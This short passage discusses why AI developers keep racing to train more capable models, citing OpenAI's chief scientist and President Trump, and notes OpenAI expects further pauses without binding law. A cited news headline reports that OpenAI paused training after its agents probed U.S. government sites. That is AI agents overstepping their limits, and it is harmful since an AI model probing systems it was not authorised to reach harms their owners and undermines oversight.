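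AI developers still have a motive to race. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing forward at all costs absurd, but he thought the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need to defend against other people's AI (quoted in Willison, 2026). President Trump made a similar argument about countries when he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*, 2026). OpenAI expects to have to pause again, and without a law that also binds its rivals, each pause will put it at risk of falling behind.
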